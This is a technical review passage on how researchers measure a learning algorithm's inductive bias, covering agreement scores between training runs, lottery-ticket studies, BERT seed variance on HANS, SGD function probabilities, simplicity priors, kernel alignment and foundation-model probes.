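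Networks can memorise random labels, so a method could have satisfied the diversity objective by memorising an arbitrary pattern of disagreement on the unlabelled images. The results rule this out, because fresh networks trained on such a pattern would probably have agreed about as rarely as those trained on the random hypothesis. This is more informative for DivDis, whose objective does not specify which half of the images the hypotheses should match on. D-BAT's objective favours the opposite of the first network's label for every unlabelled image, so its labels could be structured simply because the first network's labels were.

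It is less clear that the high scores show alignment in any stronger sense. If "aligned" means preferred by the learning algorithm, D-BAT's procedure suggests the opposite. Its first network learns the hypothesis that plain training chooses from the original labels, and its second network learns a different one only because of the added penalty. To the extent that both fit the labelled images equally well, the algorithm prefers the first network's hypothesis. The second network's hypothesis still scored between 0.82 and 0.90 without pretraining, so a hypothesis can have a high agreement score even if the algorithm would not have chosen it.

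The comparison also lacks a score for the first network's hypothesis. The diversity objective would have reduced the score by 0.13 if that hypothesis scored 0.95 on CIFAR-10, but not at all if it scored 0.82. The true hypothesis's score cannot be used instead, because plain training on the experiment's data tends to produce a different hypothesis.

The random hypothesis is a weak baseline because it mixes true and random labels, and almost any consistent rule would produce more agreement. The results for the MLPs and ViTs don't include a random hypothesis.

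Labels produced by a network may score highly regardless of the network's training objective. Atanov and colleagues obtained scores of about 0.85 on CIFAR-10 with labels from untrained networks. The hypotheses that ResNets found with DivDis and D-BAT scored slightly lower, at 0.81 and 0.82, although the training sets were different. Benoit and colleagues also found that replacing a hypothesis's labels with a network's predictions raised the hypothesis's score.

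Untrained networks may also produce labels that suit their architecture, in which case these scores reflect inductive bias too. Alignment of this kind would then be very common, so finding it in the output of D-BAT or DivDis would be weak evidence about how these methods choose among hypotheses.

The results with pretraining are also limited because the hypotheses came from pretrained networks, but Benoit and colleagues measured the scores with ResNet-50s trained from scratch. Pretraining is part of the learning algorithm, so the score of 0.86 describes how consistently a different algorithm learns those hypotheses. Two pretrained networks might agree more often, especially if they already recognise the shapes of birds from pretraining.

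Unequal class sizes could also have raised some of the scores. D-BAT has no penalty for uneven predictions, and the reported results do not include the class proportions of the hypotheses it found.

### Controls that would settle the question

Several additional measurements could separate these explanations. All of them would use the same images and training settings as the original experiment.

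| Control | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Score the hypothesis of D-BAT's first network | Whether the diversity objective lowers agreement |
| Score labels from untrained networks with the same class proportions | Whether any network's labels score this highly |
| Shuffle a found hypothesis's labels among the images and score the result | How much agreement comes from class proportions and memorisation |
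| Compare the fresh networks' predictions with the found hypothesis's own labels | Whether the hypothesis is learnable or only reproducible |
| Score the pretrained methods' hypotheses with pretrained networks | Whether those hypotheses suit the algorithm that found them |
| Score each architecture's hypotheses with the other architectures | Whether the fit is specific to one architecture |

Measuring the agreement score of D-BAT's first network would also test the rule that networks learn the hypothesis with the higher score. Plain training led to the first network's hypothesis rather than the second's, so under that rule the first should score higher. For the ViTs, the first network's score would have to exceed 0.90.

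Comparing architectures would require no new hypotheses, because Benoit and colleagues have already found some with ResNets, MLPs and ViTs on CIFAR-10. If the fit is specific to the architecture, hypotheses found with MLPs should score higher than those found with ResNets when MLPs are used to compute the score, and lower when ResNets are used. If the same hypotheses score higher in both cases, the scores probably depend more on the images, or on how easy the hypotheses are for any network to learn.

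## Evidence from lottery tickets and repeated training runs

Most experiments with the agreement score keep the learning algorithm fixed and change the labels. Research on lottery tickets instead changes the algorithm and keeps the labels fixed. A lottery ticket is a small part of a network that can train alone to about the accuracy of the whole network. Researchers change the algorithm by removing most of the network's weights and choosing the starting values of the rest. The results help show how much agreement can come from the algorithm's setup alone.

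Researchers in this field do not use the name "agreement score", but several report disagreement rates, which convert directly into agreement scores for the labels they used. They do not compare the scores of different hypotheses on the same images.

### How researchers find a ticket

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, describe the usual procedure:

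1. Start a network with random weights, train it for *k* steps and save the weights. (*k* can be 0.)
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Rewind the surviving weights to their saved values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until few enough weights remain.

Eight rounds leave 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of the weights. The ticket consists of a mask, which marks the surviving weights, and those weights' saved starting values.

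For LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, a ticket with 3.5% of the weights reached 98.2% accuracy, and the full network reached 98.3%. A random mask of the same size reached 96.7%, and the ticket's mask with new random starting weights reached 97.5%, so both the mask and the starting weights matter. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports the same for networks that learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value.

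A ticket is an unusual learning algorithm because its mask depends on the training labels. The procedure that finds the mask trains on those labels several times before the final run, so the ticket may contain information about the solution the earlier runs found.

### Runs with the same starting point

Frankle and colleagues tested whether two runs from the same starting point reach essentially the same solution. They made two copies of a network and trained them on the same images, but in different orders and with different random alterations such as cropping. Then they mixed the final weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ in 30 different proportions,

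*αW*₁ + (1 − *α*)*W*₂, with *α* between 0 and 1,

and measured the error of each mixture. The error barrier is the highest error along this line minus the average error of the two trained networks. Suppose the networks have errors of 8% and 9%. If the worst mixture has an error of 60%, the barrier is 51.5 percentage points. If it has an error of 9.5%, the barrier is only one point. Frankle and colleagues call the networks linearly connected, and the training stable, if the barrier is below two points.

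LeNet was stable from its random starting weights. With larger networks, the error of the mixtures rose to the level of random guessing. These networks became stable if the copies shared some training before separating, and most tickets needed less shared training than the full networks did.

| Network | Dataset | Full network becomes stable | Ticket becomes stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 of 63,000 | step 500 |
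| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 of 63,000 | step 1,000 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | pass 18 of 90 | pass 5 |

Very sparse tickets matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable. A ResNet-20 ticket that started from the untrained weights was unstable and finished 3.2 points below the full network, no better than a random mask. Starting from weights taken from slightly later in training made the ticket stable and accurate.

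Frankle and colleagues also found that two ResNet-20 tickets classified about 1,100 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images differently when the tickets started from untrained weights, and about 350 when they started from step 1,000. The agreement score therefore rose from about 0.89 to 0.965.

Part of this increase comes from higher accuracy, since the error fell from about 11% to 8.5%. But two networks that each misclassify 8.5% of images could disagree on up to 17% of them, and these disagreed on only 3.5%. Each network must therefore have misclassified at least 79% of the images that the other did. For the unstable tickets, the same calculation gives at least 50%.

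For full networks, the number of images classified differently showed no relation to stability, so linear connectivity cannot substitute for the agreement score. For tickets, the two measures changed together. This is good evidence that training had become more repeatable, but it does not explain why the runs converged on that particular solution.

### Relearning the pruned network

Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) found an explanation in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* by comparing tickets with the pruned network that had supplied the mask. On ImageNet, they removed 80% of the weights from ResNet-50s and started the tickets from weights saved at about the sixth pass through the data.

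The tickets ended about five times closer to the pruned network than networks with the same mask and a random start did. The straight-line distance between their weights and the pruned network's was 39 for the tickets and 216 for the networks with a random start. Only the networks with a random start had an error barrier between them and the pruned network.

Networks with nearby weights can still make different predictions, so Evci and colleagues also measured disagreement between five networks of each kind. The table shows their figures converted into agreement scores.

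| ImageNet networks | Accuracy | Agreement with each other | Agreement with the pruned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 75.7% | 0.911 | 0.906 |
| Same mask, random start | 71.2% | 0.796 | 0.797 |
| Pruned separately from different starts | 75.7% | 0.838 | 0.838 |

The tickets were as accurate as the separately pruned networks but agreed with each other much more often, so accuracy cannot explain the difference in agreement. Because the tickets shared mistakes, combining the predictions of five tickets raised accuracy by only about half a point, whereas combining those of five separately pruned networks raised it by more than two points.

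A shared starting point cannot explain the tickets' agreement either. On handwritten digits, networks with the same mask disagreed on 3.2% of images when they shared a random starting point and on 3.5% when each had its own. Tickets disagreed on only 0.4%. The starting point made a large difference only when it was the one originally used to train the network that was pruned.

Evci and colleagues also continued training from the finished pruned network. The resulting networks disagreed with it on 0.8% of the digits. Tickets, which started from the original random weights, matched it almost as closely, disagreeing on 0.9%. Evci and colleagues conclude that tickets succeed by relearning the pruned network's solution.

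A lottery ticket resembles the learner Turney describes, which remembers an earlier rule whether or not the rule was right. The ticket's inductive bias is towards whatever the earlier run happened to find, so the tickets' agreement does not show how strongly the original algorithm favoured that hypothesis. The agreement between separately pruned networks is more relevant to that question.

*Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains geometrically how a mask can preserve a solution. The mask sets some weights to zero, which restricts training to a slice of all possible weight settings. According to the paper, this slice passes through the connected region of low error that contains the full network's solution.

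### Using the mask with a new starting point

Evci and colleagues' random starts may have put the mask at an unfair disadvantage. Swapping units in a hidden layer does not change the network's output if their connections move with them. Two networks could therefore learn much the same features in a different order, and a mask made for one would remove the wrong connections from the other.

In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) corrected for this. They trained two full networks from different initial weights, found which units responded most similarly to the training images, and reordered the first network's mask to match the second network. They then applied the reordered mask to weights from early in the second network's training.

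The table shows results for five runs of each kind with 90% of the weights removed, again with disagreement converted into agreement.

| Mask and starting point | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 agreement | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket's mask, its own start | 91.2% | 0.965 | 75.4% | 0.883 |
| Reordered mask, new starts | 89.4% | 0.893 | 72.5% | 0.722 |
| Unchanged mask, new starts | 88.7% | 0.887 | 71.1% | 0.710 |
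| Networks pruned separately | 91.1% | 0.907 | 74.5% | 0.741 |

In the last three rows, agreement is within half a percentage point of accuracy, as Jiang and colleagues found in ordinary networks. In contrast, the tickets' agreement exceeds their accuracy by about 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. This excess disappears with new starting points, even when the mask has been adapted to them, so it seems to require both the mask and its own starting point.

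The mask is still useful without its original initialisation. Reordering it raised accuracy by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on CIFAR-100, and the gain was larger in wider networks, whose units are easier to match. This is evidence that the mask contains a bias that helps networks generalise. Agreement rose by no more than accuracy did, so the mask did not make the runs unusually alike.

A bias stored in the mask is hard to separate completely from closeness to an earlier solution. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) examined small artificial networks in which researchers can identify each learned feature as a code in the weights. With a random mask on the initial weights, 45.6% of the places where the trained full network had a finished code already contained a near match, compared with 66.6% with a ticket's mask. The total number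 of near matches was almost the same for both masks, but the ticket's mask kept more of them in the places where the earlier solution had its codes.

### Whether tickets transfer

A ticket that contained only the solution to one problem should be of little use for others. Morcos, Paganini and colleagues tested this in *One ticket to win them all* (2019), using six image datasets that ranged from pictures of clothing to ImageNet. They found a ticket on one dataset, gave it a new output layer, and trained it on another. They compared this transferred ticket with a ticket found on the second dataset and with a network that had a random mask and random starting weights, using six random seeds for each condition.

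Tickets from the large photograph datasets ImageNet and Places365 worked almost as well on each of the other datasets as tickets found on that dataset. Tickets from small datasets transferred less well. The number of classes also mattered, since tickets from CIFAR-100 transferred better than those from CIFAR-10, although both have 50,000 training images.

Tickets for the VGG19 network also transferred between two optimisers, stochastic gradient descent and Adam. However, tickets found with gradient descent did worse than random ones under Adam when few weights had been removed, but much better when most had been removed.

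Morcos and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that tickets contain generic inductive biases. They acknowledge that they do not know what makes the tickets special. They tested the tickets only on classifying natural images and measured only accuracy, so their results do not show whether separate runs of a transferred ticket agree.

Evci and colleagues offer a simpler interpretation, that tickets may transfer for the same reason that networks trained on large datasets are often a good starting point for training on smaller datasets. Morcos and colleagues took their starting weights after one to three passes of training on the original dataset, so a transferred ticket could carry over learned features as well as a useful mask. Testing the mask alone would require combining it with weights that had never been trained on that dataset.

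Morcos and colleagues found that shuffling a CIFAR-10 mask within each layer lowered accuracy somewhat, while shuffling it across all layers lowered accuracy far more. Much of the mask's value therefore came from how many weights it kept in each layer, rather than which ones.

The best evidence for a more specific bias in the mask comes from the mask's structure. In *Sifting out the features by pruning*, Pellegrini and Biroli (2021) trained and pruned fully connected networks, in which every unit in the first layer receives every pixel, on small versions of ImageNet pictures. The surviving connections were concentrated in small patches of the image. Pruning had produced the local structure that convolutional networks have by design. This structure disappeared when the training set was small.

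*On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) describes this as the first direct evidence that the procedure finds good inductive biases. It also reports that repeated pruning produces more local connections than removing the same number of weights at once. Local connections suit images in general, so they are more than a record of one solution. The agreement score could provide a further test. If the mask makes a fully connected network more like a convolutional one, the network's scores should rise most for hypotheses that convolutional networks learn consistently.

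### The luck of the random seed

Lottery tickets show that the setup of a learning algorithm can make its runs unusually alike. Repeated training runs of a language model can look alike on ordinary inputs and still have learned different rules.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started with BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. They trained 100 copies on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small output layer.

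On new MNLI examples, the accuracy of the 100 copies ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples, so the agreement score was 0.931. Of the 9,815 examples, 6,526 were answered correctly by every copy and 526 were answered incorrectly by every copy.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test designed to detect whether a model uses shortcuts instead of understanding grammar. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that uses this shortcut will answer that it does. Accuracy on pairs with the subject and object swapped in this way ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

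HANS has only two possible answers, so the copy that got everything wrong and the copy that got 66.2% right agreed on just 33.8% of these pairs. McCoy and colleagues do not report the average agreement, but their other figures set limits on it. Mean accuracy was 19%, so average agreement must be at least 0.19² + 0.81², or about 0.69. The standard deviation of accuracy was 17 points, so the average variance is at least 0.17² and the agreement score is at most 1 − 2 × 0.17², or about 0.94.

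HANS also includes passive sentences. "The student was stopped by the doctor" does not imply "The student stopped the doctor", but no copy got more than 4% of such pairs right.

| Sentence pairs | Accuracy of the 100 copies | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% to 84.8% | 0.931 |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% to 66.2% | between 0.69 and 0.94 |
| HANS, passives | 0% to 4% | about 0.98 or higher |

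The last figure follows from the inequality between agreement and accuracy. On average, the copies chose the wrong answer for about 99% of the passive pairs, so two copies must have agreed on at least about 98% of them.

Researchers can therefore reach different conclusions about the same 100 networks depending on which inputs they use. The ordinary MNLI examples suggest that training reliably produces one rule. The swapped sentences show that some copies rely on the shortcut much more than others, and the passives show that nearly all the copies consistently make the same mistake. These differences don't show up on the MNLI examples because the shortcut and the correct rule usually give the same answer there, just as bird and background usually match in Waterbirds. Atanov and colleagues found that scores can change across image datasets, which is another reason to choose the unseen inputs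 deliberately.

The ticket studies by Frankle, Evci, Adnan and their colleagues measured agreement only on ordinary test images, so their high scores have the same limitation.

Some differences between seeds are only sampling noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase task. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.80 points on the test set but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited supply of similar examples, so most of the variation came from the test set's limited size. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation reflected real differences between the trained models. A small spread in ordinary accuracy may therefore mean little, but the range from 0% to 66.2% on the swapped sentences is far too large to be sampling noise.

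The variation also has a structure visible in the weights. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja et al., 2022) applied the linear connectivity test to BERT models trained on MNLI. The models formed two clusters, with low barriers within each and higher ones between them. One cluster relied on shared words, while the other did better on the HANS pairs that expose this shortcut. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes splitting the 100 copies by their HANS results as essentially equivalent to splitting them by connectivity.

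This may help explain why Frankle and colleagues found no relation between connectivity and agreement in full image networks. An error barrier could indicate that two networks use different rules, even if those rules give the same answers on most ordinary test images. Testing the networks on images where likely rules, such as classifying by shape or by background, give different answers would show whether this is the reason.

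McCoy and colleagues suggest that models with stronger inductive biases would generalise more consistently. As an alternative, they propose training data that covers more kinds of sentence. This seems safer, because a stronger bias could favour the shortcut, whereas extra examples that contradict the shortcut would favour the correct rule.

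## Other measures of how well a hypothesis fits an inductive bias

The agreement score compares training runs only with each other, so it cannot show which rule they learned. Suppose 60 of 100 runs on the six bird photographs classify by background and the other 40 by shape. Two runs picked at random always agree on the two new photographs with the usual background, and they agree on each of the two where background and shape conflict with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The score is (1 + 1 + 0.52 + 0.52) / 4 = 0.76. If 60 runs used shape and 40 used background, the preference would be reversed but the score would still be 0.76.

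Other measures can distinguish these two cases because they use more information, such as the hypothesis's own labels for unseen inputs. Most of them also require more computation or stronger assumptions.

### The probability of learning each function

The most direct way to find out what an algorithm prefers is to train it many times and count how often it learns each hypothesis. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, did this for several two-class datasets. They define a function by the labels it gives to a fixed set of test inputs, so two networks have learned the same function only if they agree on every test input. The quantity they estimate is

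*P*_SGD(*f* | *S*) = the probability that a network trained on *S* learns the function *f*,

where *S* is the training set and SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard optimiser. In the bird example, this probability is 0.6 for the background hypothesis and 0.4 for the shape hypothesis. The agreement score can be calculated from these probabilities, but they cannot be recovered from the score.

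In one experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a fully connected network a million times to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images and 100 test images. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label the test images, but a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the runs. The average error was 1.88%, so the agreement score must have been at least 1 − 2 × 0.0188, or about 0.96.

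They wanted to know whether this strong preference comes from the optimiser or from the network itself. To separate the two, they considered a procedure with no optimiser: give a network random weights, keep it if it happens to fit all the training labels, and repeat. The share of the kept networks that compute *f* is

*P*_B(*f* | *S*) = *P*(*f*) / *P*(*S*)

for any function that fits the training data, and 0 for any other. *P*(*f*), called the prior, is the probability that an untrained network with random weights computes *f*. *P*(*S*) is the sum of the priors of all the functions that fit. A random network would almost never fit 10,000 labels, so they estimated *P*_B with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model of a very wide network.

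For the functions that came up most often, the probabilities under SGD and random sampling typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under random sampling. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with film reviews, ionosphere measurements and pictures of clothing, and across several architectures and optimisers. They conclude that most of the inductive bias is already present before training, and that the optimiser makes smaller adjustments.

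An earlier paper, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), reported the same kind of match for small logical functions, along with possible evidence that SGD sometimes departs from random sampling.

*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) argues that SGD is a poor substitute for random sampling of this kind. In the case it analyses, SGD eventually settles on a line within the space of possible weights, whereas random sampling spreads over the whole space. But this argument is about weights, and different weights can compute the same function. For example, a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another computes the same function with weights 1 and 6 as with 2 and 3. Two procedures can therefore favour different weights but learn the same functions with similar frequencies.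 The argument also concerns where SGD ends up in the long run, whereas Mingard and colleagues usually stopped training as soon as a network fitted the training data.

Function probabilities can test all three claims about a hypothesis. It is reproducible if a few similar functions account for most runs, and learnable if those functions match its own labels. If the training data also fit a rival, comparing the two probabilities shows which one the algorithm prefers. (The experiments used ordinary labels and did not set up such rivals.)

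The main drawback is that each estimate took between 10,000 and a million trained networks, compared with as few as two for the agreement score. The method also needs a small test set, typically of 50 or 100 inputs. With 5,000 test images and an error of 2%, each run would get about 100 images wrong, so hardly any two runs would make exactly the same predictions.

### The prior of an untrained network

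If the prior *P*(*f*) largely determines what a network learns, it matters which functions the prior favours. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied this preference in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions. They measured each function's complexity *K* with a version of Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low for repetitive outputs.

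With suitable initial weights, the probability of a function falls with its complexity roughly as

*P*(*f*) ∝ 2^(−*K*).

The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*, which cancels the fall in each function's probability. For example, a particular function with *K* = 20 is 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as likely as one with *K* = 60, but there are about a trillion times as many functions with *K* = 60. An untrained network is therefore about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one, whereas a function picked at random from the full list would almost certainly be complex.

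If the bias were slightly weaker, with the probability falling only as 2^(−*K*/2), functions with *K* = 60 would together be 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as those with *K* = 20.

Mingard and colleagues tested this by increasing the spread of the initial weights from 1 to 8 in a network with ten layers. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one, but this was not enough to offset the greater number of complex functions. They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The version with the weaker bias did much worse when the correct function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. Fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 also generalised less well when their initial weights were more spread out, although these datasets are too large for the full calculation.

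An untrained network's preference for simple functions also depends on its components. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) found that this preference comes from common design choices such as ReLU activations, residual connections and layer normalisation. Other designs can favour more complex functions.

#### Why labels from random networks are easy to learn

The prior helps explain why Atanov and colleagues obtained high agreement scores with labels from untrained networks. Labelling images with an untrained network amounts to drawing a hypothesis from *P*(*f*). If training is roughly equivalent to drawing from the same prior and keeping only functions that fit the training labels, then the network that supplied the labels is like one more trained network, because it fits those labels and comes from the same distribution.

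A trained network should therefore match the hypothesis about as often as it matches another trained network. For labels of this kind,

expected accuracy = expected agreement score.

This is a special case of Jiang and colleagues' result that accuracy equals agreement when the ensemble is calibrated. The way the labels are chosen here guarantees calibration on average, so a high score is good evidence that the hypothesis is learnable. For hypotheses in general, a high score is not good evidence of learnability.

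The equation does not require accuracy and agreement to be high. If the prior strongly favours simple functions, only a few functions remain likely after fitting the training data, and most runs will agree. If it favours complex functions, many remain likely, and both accuracy and agreement could be close to chance. This is consistent with Atanov and colleagues' caution that their result depends on how the weights are initialised.

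The explanation is approximate, because SGD does not exactly reproduce random sampling. Atanov and colleagues also made the two classes the same size, so their hypotheses were not exact draws from the prior.

### The information needed to generalise

Another approach is to ask how rare good hypotheses are among those that fit the training data. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, define the inductive bias that a task requires as

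*I* = −log₂ *P*(test error ≤ *ε* | the hypothesis fits the training data),

where *ε* is the highest acceptable error. The result is in bits, and each extra bit means that good hypotheses are half as common.

In the bird example, 16 hypotheses fit the six training photographs. If all are equally likely, finding the one that gets all four new photographs right takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If one mistake is acceptable, five of the 16 are good enough, and finding one of them takes log₂(16/5), or about 1.7 bits.

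The value of *I* depends on which hypotheses count as possible and how likely each one is. If the possible hypotheses are those that a particular network learns, and the network learns shape in 40% of runs, then shape requires only −log₂ 0.4, or about 1.3 bits. When no errors are acceptable, *I* is the negative base-2 logarithm of the function probability.

Boopathy and colleagues first used a very broad set of hypotheses, limited only in how rapidly their outputs can vary. They derived an upper bound on *I* and then approximated it, assuming among other things that the images of each class lie on a separate sphere. The result was about 10⁴¹ bits for ImageNet and 10¹⁴⁵ for Omniglot, a task in which a model must learn to recognise each handwritten character from one example. They say the measure is not meant to give precise quantities.

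*Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy, Yue and colleagues, 2024) replaces the bound with a direct estimate. The researchers sample hypotheses that fit the training data, at least approximately, and record the test error of each one. Good hypotheses may be too rare to appear in the sample, so they fit a curve to the errors and use it to estimate how often the error would fall below *ε*. The table shows the results in bits for two sets of hypotheses, one from a general-purpose kernel method and the other from training a nine-layer fully connected network many times.

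| Task | 2023 upper bound | Kernel hypotheses | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 4.4 × 10⁹ | 29 | 1.0 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4 × 10³² | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot | 1.8 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

(The pendulum task differed somewhat between the two papers.)

One bit for the pendulum means that about half of the trained networks reach the target error. On CIFAR-10, 327.3 bits means that about one in 3 × 10⁹⁸ would reach it. Nobody could check this by training more networks, so the estimate depends on the fitted curve being accurate far beyond the observed errors.

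The gap between the last two columns is more informative than either number. On CIFAR-10, choosing a trained network instead of a kernel hypothesis saves more than 2,300 bits, which suggests that the network's inductive bias suits these photographs much better. On Omniglot, it saves fewer than 1,000 bits. Ordinary networks have no built-in tendency to compare a new character with the labelled examples.

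Both papers also use the measure to quantify how much inductive bias a particular model provides, by setting *ε* to the model's test error. The calculation uses nothing else about the model, so on any one task it can only rank models by accuracy. It also gives some surprising results. On CIFAR-10, for example, the 2024 paper assigns 0 bits to AlexNet, a convolutional network, meaning that typical networks in the fully connected comparison set do at least as well.

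The measure tests whether a hypothesis is learnable. Researchers could also use it to test preference by calculating it for two rival hypotheses that both fit the training set. If 60% of runs learn background and 40% learn shape, background requires 0.74 bits and shape requires 1.32. The difference of 0.58 bits measures the preference for background. The measure does not directly test reproducibility, because it records how many runs reach the target hypothesis but not whether the other runs agree with each other.

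### Alignment with a kernel

For some learning algorithms, a formula can predict how well a hypothesis fits the inductive bias without training any networks. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression uses it to predict a new input's label from the training labels, based on how similar the new input is to each training input. Very wide networks trained in a certain way behave like kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

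Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression*, derived a formula for the expected error. A kernel divides any target it can represent into uncorrelated components. Each has an eigenvalue *η*, which is larger for components that the kernel learns more easily. If the labels contain no noise, the share of component *i*'s squared error that remains after *P* training examples is

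*E*ᵢ = *κ*² / [(1 − *γ*)(*κ* + *Pη*ᵢ)²].

Two quantities in the formula depend on all the components together:

*κ* = *λ* + Σⱼ *κη*ⱼ / (*κ* + *Pη*ⱼ) and *γ* = Σⱼ *Pη*ⱼ² / (*κ* + *Pη*ⱼ)².

Here *λ* sets how strongly the method penalises complicated solutions. The larger *η*ᵢ is, the faster the error of component *i* falls. The total error is the average of the *E*ᵢ, weighted by how much of the target lies in each component.

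#### An example with two components

Consider bird photographs in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. Let *b* be 1 for water and −1 for land, and let *s* be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. Suppose the kernel measures the similarity of two photographs as

*K* = 0.9 *bb*′ + 0.1 *ss*′,

where *b*′ and *s*′ describe the second photograph. Two different kinds of bird on the same background have a similarity of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The same kind of bird on different backgrounds has a similarity of −0.8. Background is the strong component, with an eigenvalue of 0.9, and shape is the weak one, with an eigenvalue of 0.1.

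With *P* = 10 and *λ* = 0.86, the equations give *κ* = 1 and *γ* = 0.106. If the target is the background, the remaining error is

1 / [0.894 × (1 + 9)²] ≈ 0.011.

If the target is the shape, it is

1 / [0.894 × (1 + 1)²] ≈ 0.28.

The table shows how the remaining error falls with more examples.

| Target | 10 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| Half background, half shape | 14.5% | 0.3% |
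| Shape only | 28% | 0.7% |

The kernel can learn either target, but it needs roughly ten times as many examples to learn shape as accurately as background. These are squared errors, so they can be large even when the predicted class is right. For example, a prediction of 0.5 when the target is 1 still has the correct sign.

The same kernel also shows which hypothesis the algorithm is biased toward. Suppose the training set contains only the six original photographs, in which bird and background always match. If kernel regression fits these labels exactly, its prediction for any photograph is 0.9*b* + 0.1*s*. For a waterbird on land, this is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, so the prediction is "landbird". The prediction matches the background in every photograph where bird and background conflict.

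The agreement score would not show any of this, because kernel regression has no randomness and so, like a nearest-neighbour classifier, gives every hypothesis a score of 1.

#### Real data and real networks

Canatar and colleagues tested their theory on two pairs of handwritten digits, using the NTK of a two-layer network. The error fell faster for telling 0 from 1 than for telling 8 from 9, as the formula predicted. The eigenvalues for the two pairs were too similar to explain the difference, but the pairs differed in how much of each target lay in the strongest components. The researchers call this task-model alignment and measure it by the cumulative power *C*(*ρ*), the share of the target in the first *ρ* components. In the bird example, *C*(1) is 1 for background and 0 for shape.

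*Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias* applies the same kind of analysis to groups of neurons. It also finds that good generalisation requires the target to align with the strongest components, and that these components matter most when there is little training data.

Kernel alignment can compare many hypotheses on the same images with little extra computation, because the components and eigenvalues do not depend on the labels and researchers need to calculate them only once. That calculation can be large, since a kernel for 45,000 images has about two billion entries.

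The main limitation is that real networks are not infinitely wide. Canatar and colleagues found that the theory matched a network with 50,000 hidden units only up to a certain number of training examples. In the experiment with even and odd digits, Mingard and colleagues found that the NTK missed functions that accounted for about a third of the probability under SGD, although SGD found every function that the NTK returned. Ordinary networks can also learn new features during training, whereas the kernel stays fixed, so a real network may still be able to learn a hypothesis that is poorly aligned with the kernel.

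### Probing a foundation model with small datasets

Kernel alignment and repeated training from scratch are hard to apply to a large pretrained model, whose inductive bias comes mostly from its pretraining data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the inductive bias probe for such models. The probe tests whether a model's bias matches a proposed description of the world, such as the laws of motion.

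The probe fine-tunes the model separately on many small artificial datasets that are consistent with the proposed description. Each dataset is too small to determine the labels of other inputs, so the model's predictions for those inputs show its bias. A model with the matching bias should make similar predictions for inputs that represent the same underlying state under the description, and it should be able to make different predictions for inputs that represent different states.

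For example, researchers could fine-tune an image model on a few bird photographs at a time, with labels that depend only on the kind of bird. If the model's bias is towards shape, it should give the same label to a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land. If it often gives them different labels because of the background, its bias does not match that description.

Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to a model trained to predict planetary orbits. The model predicted the orbits well, but it did not apply Newtonian mechanics when they fine-tuned it on related physics tasks. It seemed to have learned shortcuts that worked for particular tasks. Its good orbit predictions were therefore not evidence that it had learned the underlying law.

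The probe comes closer to testing preference than the agreement score does, because a small dataset is always consistent with several hypotheses. The probe requires many fine-tuning runs. It also needs a specific description to test, so it can't discover a bias that nobody has proposed. The result may also depend on how the researchers fine-tune the model.

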